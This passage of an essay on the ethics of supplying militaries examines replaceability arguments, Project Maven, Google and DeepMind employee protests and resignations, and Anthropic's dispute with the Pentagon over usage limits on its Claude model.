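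These arguments matter to the many firms that supply a small part of a large project. At least 32 companies were working on the Pentagon's Project Maven by March 2026, and any of them might have thought its part too small to notice. But neither argument deals with a firm that a rival would replace. If one bandit stays at home and another hungry man takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans.

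### What a refusal can still change

Glover takes the excuse about replacement more seriously. His example is a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons and says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover replies that the scientist should count all the effects of his decision. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. His colleagues may think less of weapons work because he turned it down. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Williams uses the same choice, faced by his chemist George, to raise the question of conscience.

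Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people abandon a currency, others lose confidence in it and abandon it too. Similarly, each firm that refuses to sell to an army may make it easier for the next to refuse, and each that agrees may make refusal look eccentric. Glover warns that nobody can predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will go. He also admits that taking the job might do more good in some cases, such as that of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

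Glover thinks it does not help much to ask what would happen if everyone sold such weapons. The fair question is what would happen if everyone sold them whenever someone else otherwise would, and the answer is the same as before. A country that disarmed because the world would be better if every country did might be destroyed.

Competition has a more predictable effect. Suppose an outlaw state has $100 million to spend on drones, and the only company that will sell to it charges $1 million each. The state can buy 100. When a second company makes an offer, the price falls to $800,000 and the state can buy 125. The second company has added 25 drones even if it loses the contract, because the first company cut its price to beat the offer. The effect is probably large for a second supplier and small for a tenth. A cheaper deal can also free money for other things, so Christensen says an exporter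 has to know whether the regime would spend the savings on schools or on more weapons.

In software, a new supplier often does not replace an existing one. Vincent reported that the Pentagon kept Gemini on its internal portal when it added ChatGPT and Grok. Staff can use any of the three for routine work, which supports the claim that such firms are replaceable, but the Pentagon presumably thought three would be more useful than one.

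### Expressed harms

Christensen's most original reply is meant to work even if another seller would supply the same quantity of weapons at the same price and on the same date. By offering weapons to a tyrant, a seller signals to the tyrant's victims that it gives their interests little weight. If the victims reasonably interpret the offer this way and are distressed by it, they suffer what Christensen calls an expressed harm. Consequentialists should count this harm, because distress makes people's lives worse.

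Even if a rival would supply the same weapons, a firm's offer to sell them to a regime adds to any offers the rival makes, because several sellers can court the same regime at once. Britain, for example, hosts an arms fair in London every two years and has invited Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, among others. Other countries' invitations do not cancel Britain's. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen writes that each invitation "sends an additional insult".

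A seller might protest that it means no insult, since it sells only when the sale will make no difference. Christensen doubts that the victims would believe this, or that they have any reason to. The seller could perhaps convince them by sharing its profits with them. Britain, for example, could have given some of the tear gas money to Hong Kong's democracy movement.

The reply succeeds logically, because it shows that a sale can do harm that nobody else would have done. The size of that harm is less clear. People under air attack presumably worry far more about the bombs than about the attitudes of the companies that supplied them, and Christensen accepts that the benefits of a sale could outweigh the insult. A firm could also avoid giving offence by selling in secret. Christensen answers that the arms trade needs openness for other reasons, such as exposing corruption. This is true, but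 it means that expressed harm alone is not a reason against a secret sale.

### What a partly replaceable firm adds

Few suppliers are either irreplaceable or perfectly replaceable. Suppose that if a firm refuses to sell an army some targeting software, a rival will deliver 90% of the capability six months later. Over five years, the firm would provide 60 months of full capability. The rival would provide nothing for six months and then 90% for 54 months, which is worth 48.6 months. The firm therefore adds 11.4 months, or 19% of the total. In general:

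Share added = 1 − rival's quality × (1 − delay ÷ period of use)

| Period of use | Months of full capability from the firm | From the rival | Share the firm adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 12 | 5.4 | 55% |
| 5 years | 60 | 48.6 | 19% |
| 10 years | 120 | 102.6 | 14.5% |

The effect of a particular sale can differ greatly from these averages. If a war starts and ends within the first six months, the sale accounts for everything the software did in it. If the war comes in the third year, the sale adds only the 10% by which the firm's product is better than the rival's. That 10% might mean no extra deaths or a great many, depending on which targets the rival's software would have missed.

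The rival may also not step in. If there is a 70% chance that it will, and otherwise the army gets nothing, the firm should expect to add 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 43%. A 30% chance that no rival steps in therefore more than doubles the contribution for which the firm is responsible.

The same calculation applies to the software's benefits. Suppose that over five years it would save 500 people from an unjust attack, and the army would also use it to kill 100 people wrongfully. If the firm adds 19% of both, it saves 95 people and contributes to 19 wrongful deaths, which is still a ratio of five to one. With the numbers reversed, five people would still be killed wrongfully for each one saved. So being replaceable cannot turn a bad sale into a good one. It only shrinks the harm and the benefit together, and if the firm is perfectly replaceable, its own profit is all that is left to consider.

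An executive cannot consistently say both that the country needs the firm's help and that refusing would change nothing, because a firm adds almost nothing to national defence by selling what another firm would supply equally well. If no other firm could do the job, the firm has the strongest duty to supply a just army, but also the least excuse for supplying an unjust one.

However, the harm and the benefit may not shrink equally. Suppose the firm's software would lead to 20 wrongful deaths a year and a cruder rival's to 40. Over five years, the firm's would cause 100 deaths and the rival's, starting six months later, would cause 180, so selling would prevent 80 deaths. That would be an excellent reason to sell, but it is not the inconsequence argument, because it claims that the sale makes an important difference. The firm would need evidence that it is more careful than its rival, since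 most firms probably believe that about themselves.

### Project Maven

Defenders of military sales often have Project Maven in mind. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 with an initial $70 million, after Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, grew concerned about China's progress in military AI. Google supplied AI for analysing drone video, under a contract worth an estimated $9 million. By December, intelligence analysts were using Maven to support drone missions against Islamic State.

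In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a military contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away*. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that managers at first stood firm and several employees resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

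Palantir took over and could build on existing work, because ECS Federal, a contractor, had led the AI integration since 2017. Anduril joined in 2018, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed.

Maven became much faster and larger. In an exercise that began in 2020, its software found a tank in satellite images and, once a person had approved the target, signalled a rocket launcher to fire. The process took 743 minutes, which the army later cut to less than a minute. A senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. In February 2024 the US military used it to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for Maven's main software from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version the same year. American forces used Maven again in the 2026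 war with Iran, in which they struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

### Google's return

After the dispute, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The promise did not rule out other military work, and in December 2022 Google won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract. In February 2025 it removed the promise, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Five months later, it was one of the four developers the Pentagon had engaged, according to Albon.

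Google's role at the Pentagon then grew quickly. The department launched its internal AI portal in December 2025 with Gemini as the chatbot. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the portal had reached 1.5 million daily users by June.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had signed a letter opposing such a deal the day before Google confirmed it. The agreement says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google must adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

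Google still has some ethical limits on military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that respond to spoken commands. It cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. The Next Web infers that Google will sell the military a general model but will not build a weapon. That distinction is hard to maintain on a classified network, where Google cannot see how the military uses the model.

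Google defended the agreement by saying it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies serving national security, as Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported. Saying that other firms also sell is different from saying that they would sell in Google's place. OpenAI and xAI already had classified agreements when Google signed, so Google's deal gave the Pentagon an extra supplier.

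### What Maven is evidence for

Google's refusal did not stop Maven, which a rich and determined customer wanted. Nobody knows whether it made a difference, because there is no way to see how the programme would have gone with Google still on it. Google had some of the world's best image-recognition researchers. With their help, Maven might have gone from 743 minutes to one several years sooner, in which case the refusal spared some people Maven would have targeted and perhaps led to the deaths of some soldiers it would have protected. Or Palantir and the others may have been just as quick. Comparing Maven's accuracy before and after the handover would give better evidence than its later success does. Anyone who cites Maven to prove that refusing is futile should also accept that American defence managed without Google.

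The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives a firmer figure for delay. In March 2026 the department ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and in September Vincent reported that it expected to finish moving its classified work by October. At that pace the switch would take about seven months, for a customer with other leading developers ready to replace Anthropic. A small army with one possible supplier might wait much longer. The figure also doesn't show whether the replacements work as well.

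The effect on cost is harder to judge. The later Maven contract has a ceiling more than a hundred times the estimated value of Google's, but it covers far more software and users. If Google had bid against Palantir, the Pentagon might have paid less, or it might have bought more.

Google's refusal had its clearest effect on Google itself. Nolan writes that the dispute made the company wary of any defence project, and its promise not to work on weapons lasted nearly seven years. By getting Google to turn down a $9 million contract, employees may have kept one of the world's leading AI developers out of weapons work for most of that time, which could matter more than their effect on Maven. In Glover's example of the scientist, the excuse that someone else would do the work leaves out side effects of this kind.

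Other companies did not follow. Microsoft publicly defended its military work that same year, and the withdrawal gave firms with fewer doubts an opportunity. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, its rivals accepted them. Some people at Google still object. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, and *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported two researchers' departures in October.

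By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks. Each new agreement made the other suppliers easier to replace and so less able to insist on limits. Any of the eight can now say that the Pentagon would manage without it, and is probably right, but only because the other seven have agreed to sell.

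## Conscience and integrity among employees

An engineer is usually easier to replace than a company, so she may be even more tempted to think that her refusal would change nothing. The best-known reply is in Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that the post would go to a rival with no scruples who would push the work along faster.

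The shopkeeper who declines to sell the soldier a bullet leaves the villager no worse off, but George's refusal probably makes things worse, since his family stays poor and the weapons arrive sooner. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's well-being, would therefore tell him to take the job. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and he is also troubled that utilitarians find it obvious.

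### What Williams means by integrity

Williams traces the utilitarian answer to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under this doctrine, if George turns the job down, he is responsible for the extra weapons his rival develops. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarizes the objection that the doctrine makes us responsible for what other people do. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions.

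Williams's other objection concerns integrity, the tie between a person's actions and the commitments they live by. Most people have some projects they would happily drop for a better offer and a few they build their lives around. Even if opposing chemical weapons is one of those few for George, a utilitarian still expects him to set it aside as soon as a stranger's enthusiasm for the work means that doing so would produce a better outcome overall. What George does with his life would then depend on what other people planned to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

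Utilitarians can try to reach Williams's verdict on utilitarian grounds. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* lists remote effects they might appeal to, such as the damage to George's state of mind and the precedent he would set. These effects could be enough to justify refusing, but they are an odd reason for George to refuse. He objects to what the weapons do to people, and would still object if someone offered him a pill to make him feel better about it.

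Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. He believes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot one villager to save the other nineteen. One difference between the cases is that Jim knows who will die if he refuses, whereas nobody can say how much faster the rival would work or whether anyone would use the results.

### The charge of self-indulgence

Critics reply that George is being self-indulgent, because he protects his own conscience while his children and the weapons' future victims suffer for it. A utilitarian might add that his reluctance is squeamishness, an unpleasant feeling to weigh against everything else and, if possible, to get over. Williams answers that moral feelings, unlike nausea, are part of how a person judges what is right, so someone who treats them as a nuisance has already given up part of his moral identity.

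In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams distinguishes caring about what one's action does from caring about how it reflects on oneself. A chemist may well be self-indulgent if he refuses because he likes to think of himself as the sort of man who refuses, but not if he refuses because he is thinking of people choking on gas.

This answers the charge against George's motives but not the complaint that other people bear the consequences of his refusal. Integrity plausibly permits a person to refuse when refusing does some harm to others, but not when the harm is grave enough. Suppose an engineer is the only person who can repair the software of an interceptor that protects a city from an aggressor's missiles, and the missiles are already in the air. She is like the only swimmer near a drowning person, and a lifelong dislike of military work would be a poor reason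 for walking away.

Integrity does not excuse taking part in a wrong. If a programmer writes code for an unjust war, it will help kill the same people whether she is wholly committed to the war or cynical about it. Integrity is therefore a much better justification for a refusal than for a sale.

### Whether a company can have integrity

Companies talk about their values as if they had consciences, and a founder might use George's argument to explain why the firm refused to sell to an army. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a useful case because its commitments were formal. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Google bought the laboratory in 2014 on the promise that its AI would never be used for military purposes. In 2018 the laboratory signed a public pledge, as an organisation, not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its co-founders,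 including chief executive Demis Hassabis, also signed, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's revised AI principles, which dropped the company's promise about weapons. He later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objects that a real principle has to rule something out in advance, so that nobody can argue it away when breaking it looks worthwhile.

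Turner's complaint makes sense only if an organisation can have commitments and betray them. In one sense it can, because it makes decisions by settled procedures and its promises outlast the people who made them. But George's argument also depends on his having one life, which taking the job would turn against what he has cared about most. If a board drops a pledge, the company just has a new policy, and any alienation is suffered by the people who shared the old commitment and still have to work there.

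A large company therefore can't appeal to its own integrity as George can. It needs reasons about the customer, the product or the promises it has made, and breaking a promise can be wrong whether or not the company has anything like a conscience. A firm that five Quakers own and run is different because its refusal to arm anyone is their own refusal, whereas Google has far too many owners and employees for its refusal to be theirs in the same way.

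### What engineers agreed to

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she knew nothing at the time about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. She learned what she could about it while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. She now calls her old job "building the nice face of the devil". Google has said that its work with Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

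Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on Azure, its cloud service. He told In These Times that he later discovered, to his horror, that the Israeli military was using Azure in the war (*AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). His complaint about consent is stronger than Liguori's because the military was using the product he had helped build. Liguori objected to her employer's other business, which her work helped only by making the company look good.

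An employer can reply that neither of them was promised anything about customers. An engineer who takes a job at a cloud company agrees to help run servers, and the company decides who rents them. Nimbus had been public knowledge for two years when Liguori arrived. This reply is fair to someone who joined Google's cloud business, which was openly pursuing government contracts, but it is weaker at DeepMind. A recruit there in 2023 who asked about weapons would have found both Google's promise and the laboratory's own pledge. A firm may change its policy, but people who chose it over other employers because of such a promise have lost something they relied on.

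A firm owes its employees at least notice of military work, because they can't consent to work they don't know about. But telling them that an army has become a customer rarely reveals what the army is doing. Turner writes that Google never announced its classified agreement internally, and that he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night.

Employees who object to military work can reasonably ask for a transfer when that work is separate from the company's other projects. If three engineers at a mapping company of 300 don't want to adapt its maps for artillery, their manager can move them to hiking maps with little disruption. Many democracies let conscripts refuse to carry arms even in wartime, and a company can usually spare an objector more easily than an army can. But a company that sells one general AI model to everyone may have no civilian team to offer, because improving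 the model's reasoning also makes it more useful to the Pentagon. The company could offer objectors work on something it doesn't sell to armed forces, or enough severance pay to support them while they look for another job.

Whether employees who stay have agreed to the work also depends on how freely they can leave. Because George is poor, accepting the job would be weak evidence that he approved of the work. Liguori had signed an agreement not to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and she feared a lawsuit more than dismissal. In early November 2026, after she had spoken out anyway, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Nasr says that Microsoft dismissed him by telephone the day after he organised a vigil on its campus for the dead of Gaza in October 2024.

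### Colleagues who disagree

A right to refuse military work protects the employee who uses it, but a right to stop the contract also binds colleagues, some of whom may badly want the work. An engineer who joined a company to strengthen her country's defences has commitments too, and a petition that ends the project would alienate her from them just as a military contract alienates a pacifist from hers. Integrity is a reason to let each of them choose her own work, but the firm can't use it to decide whose wishes should prevail.

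Petitions are also poor evidence of what staff as a whole think, because they count only supporters. The April 2026 letter against classified work gathered more than 600 signatures at Google. In These Times, which sympathises with the protesters, concedes that such revolts involve a small fraction of the workforce. Some of the people who didn't sign will have disagreed with the letter, but others will have worried about their careers, so a secret ballot would be better evidence.

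Even a unanimous employee vote on a military contract would leave out most of the people the contract affects. Google's staff don't represent the hospitals that rent the same servers or the soldiers whom better intelligence might keep alive. In a democracy, voters choose the government that sets defence policy, and it would be strange to let a few thousand engineers overrule them.

That objection has force against a staff veto over a product the army can't get elsewhere, but little against an employee's refusal to take part. An election entitles a government to decide what equipment it wants, but it doesn't oblige any citizen to build it. Elections also don't represent foreigners. Liguori is an Italian living in London, and presumably can't vote in either of the countries whose armies she didn't want to help. The civilians those armies may harm usually can't vote there either, and employees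 who speak up for them at least bring their interests into the discussion.

### What surveys have found

In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, published a survey of AI professionals in the United States. Most respondents felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. The survey's title contrasts "Cool Projects" with "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized the survey in *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021). The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and before the Pentagon bought chatbots.

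For his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Andrew Bowne surveyed business decision-makers, rather than engineers, at AI companies of different sizes, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. He concluded that the industry sees the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and that contract law and slow purchasing rules are among the biggest obstacles keeping firms away.

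Bowne serves in the US military and wanted to help it buy more AI, but his conclusion is plausible given how many firms have since signed contracts with it. Still, a company's engineers may not share their managers' enthusiasm for a customer. His results explain why a company might want a military contract, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its staff would accept one.

The newest study, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), surveyed computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. It received 129 full or partial responses, and most of its results come from 90 people who were in their final year or had just graduated. Respondents first reported which companies they had applied to, and only later how they felt about their work serving military purposes. People whose answers conflicted, such as someone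 who objected to military use but had applied to Amazon, were then confronted with the conflict.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Not concerned about military use of their work | 48% |
| Concerned or strongly concerned about it | 30% |
| Share of their field that they thought was concerned or strongly concerned | 17% |
| Men who were not concerned | 58% |
| Other respondents who were not concerned | 30% |
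| Average rank of pay among job considerations (1 is most important) | 2.31 |
| Average rank of ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethical concerns came last of the six considerations in the survey. Some respondents liked the idea of military work, and one wrote that "it would be an honor to serve my country". Others were desperate, including one who would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Several gave the older chemist's argument that the company would hire someone else. Among respondents who had some ethical concern and had applied to a company involved in the practice, only 55% said learning about it made them less likely to apply. That figure covers concerns about privacy, labour conditions, the environment and mental health as well as military use.

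These numbers are rough. The sample is small, and two thirds of the main group were in Canada. People who answer unpaid surveys also tend to be more socially engaged than average, so the true level of concern may be lower. "Military purposes" is also very broad. Some who worried about it said their answer would depend on what their own team was doing, or that they would feel differently about a firm that developed arms directly. When asked what would make them reconsider a company, one respondent wrote that they might still apply to one that sold cloud services to the military, but would take those sales into account when deciding whether to accept a job. Someone who has no objection to military use in general might still refuse to work on targeting.

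The gap between 30% and 17% is the most useful result for anyone organising a protest. If it holds among working engineers, those who object have more allies than they think, and may be keeping quiet because they believe they are alone. Turner tested something like this at Google DeepMind in February 2026, when he posted a message in a staff channel urging the industry to stand by Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He noted who they were and approached them privately about a petition.

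### The resignations of 2026

TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind staff had already signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. Some staff began to leave in 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, also resigned that March after her company made its agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI defended the agreement's limits to NPR (2026) and promised to keep discussing the matter with employees.

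Turner tried for months to prevent a similar agreement at Google. He began by opposing its cloud sales to immigration agencies, after federal agents shot two people dead in January. His petition, which about 250 people signed within a day or two, asked Dean to use his influence. He also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. A review body appointed by the chief scientist would examine contracts and report to AI staff every year if management overrode it. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never did.

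Google signed in late April. Turner writes that he could no longer do any work: "My brain said 'no.'" This is close to what Williams means by alienation. Turner also made a sacrifice like George's, since he left without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android software, resigned in June, and Collins reports that he called the decision "unavoidable". Dean had left by August. Turner thinks Dean honoured his 2018 pledge by leaving, but notes that nothing public shows he left because of the Pentagon.

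DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He resigned in early October, and Liguori formally resigned on the 20th. Liguori had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the agreement became public. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's interviews with both.

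Kirsch and Liguori left for different reasons, which affects what Google could have done to keep them. Kirsch complained that the company seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and little ability to see that use, so better terms might have kept him. Liguori did not want to help armies kill people at all. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she also said she no longer believed that the kind of AI the company was racing to build would do more good than harm, an objection that no usage restriction could have resolved.

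Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns, and forbids retaliation. A good procedure would matter, but Google's reply doesn't answer Kirsch's point about control. Liguori's account also makes the channels sound less open than Google suggests. She told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting, and that the company deleted articles she had shared if they contained the word "genocide".

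Other employees have sought a formal say through union recognition. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a bid that would cover about 1,000 people tied to DeepMind's London office. They wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. The company told AFP that there had been no vote to unionise. According to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, the company then declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered discussions. The right to refuse is the easiest of these demands to justify, since it leaves colleagues free to do the work.

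### Whether protest changed a contract

No public evidence shows that the protests of 2026 changed the terms of any military contract. Their clearest effect was to weaken some Pentagon officials' confidence in Google. In March some Google and OpenAI researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and Dean added his name at Turner's urging. Turner quotes a New York Times report from that month in which people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. The officials remembered the company's withdrawal from Project Maven, and the brief made them worry that it might back out again.

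That reluctance may have slowed the agreement, but it didn't prevent it. Turner finds no binding concession to the staff who objected and judges the terms weaker than OpenAI's. Google did pull out of the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, but that was in February, before most of this campaign, so the spring's letters can't explain it. Employees would find it even harder to change Nimbus. Breese reports that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from denying their services to particular parts of the Israeli government, so Google could not give in to its staff by cutting off only the defence ministry.

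Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from that ministry is a more plausible example of a successful protest. Nasr's group had been protesting for months, but the company acted after journalists described the data on its servers. The protests may have made managers more willing to act on the reporting, or the reporting alone may have been enough.

Google's staff had more success in 2018, when far more of them protested and the contract was tiny. The company also gave up its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. By 2026 the Pentagon had several other AI suppliers and had shown with Anthropic that it would punish a firm for refusing its terms. Turner concluded early on that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, but that losing ten people it couldn't easily replace might matter more. He hoped that Dean alone would be enough. A current DeepMind employee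 told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who leave, and called this a possible "changing of the guard".

If everyone with scruples resigns, a laboratory keeps the people least likely to object to the next contract or to report a misuse, a danger George's older colleague would recognise. That is a reason for some objectors to stay, if they can achieve something there. Turner doubts they can, and asks when having a say would ever help if it couldn't secure one binding term in this agreement. He admits it may have averted something worse, but thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

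A researcher whom the company needs has the most influence before it signs a military contract, when she can say which terms would make her leave. If she resigns after the contract is in force, she keeps her integrity but can no longer use the threat of leaving to influence the terms.

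## Selling with limits on use, and who should set them

Researchers who bargain over a military contract before their employer signs it usually ask for usage restrictions, which offer a middle position between refusing to supply an army and supplying it for any purpose. An army may use a language model to summarise reports, plan supply routes and translate intercepted messages. Someone who objects to only one or two uses can ask the firm to forbid those and allow the rest. The difficulty is deciding who should choose the forbidden uses and how to enforce the ban. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented test of both questions, because two federal courts have examined it.

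### The two limits Anthropic kept

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recounts what followed in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), her 27 August ruling, which rests mostly on undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it obtained through Anthropic's partners. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon also cleared the company to support top secret projects.

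Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for other customers. By January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, some kinds of intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But Anthropic had always forbidden the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target, judges that the conditions for an attack are met and fires.

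Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for restricting Claude's use in surveillance and in autonomous warfare. He thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Better technology could therefore remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but it would make the worry about surveillance worse.

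### From ultimatum to blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and agree to all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

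Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems or spy through them. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin points out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

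On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a firm selling boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this ban on dealing with Anthropic.

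Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in San Francisco and Washington on the same day. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. In April, the appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic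 PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | Lin, San Francisco, August | Katsas, Washington, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law in question? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
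| Did Anthropic pose one? | No, because nobody had a concrete reason to expect sabotage | Yes, because the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as intended |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The judges disagreed most sharply about the Pentagon's motive. Katsas, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observes that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million and acted only when negotiations failed. Lin replies, in effect, that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation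 after the press had covered the dispute. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The timing doesn't settle this, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it supports Lin's view. A department that merely wanted different terms would have had little reason to mention the press or to forbid a boot maker from using Claude. But Katsas is probably right that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had signed.

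Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it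 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In the meantime, Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon work but not from work for the rest of the government. After the first rulings in the spring, the trade news site MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other customers.

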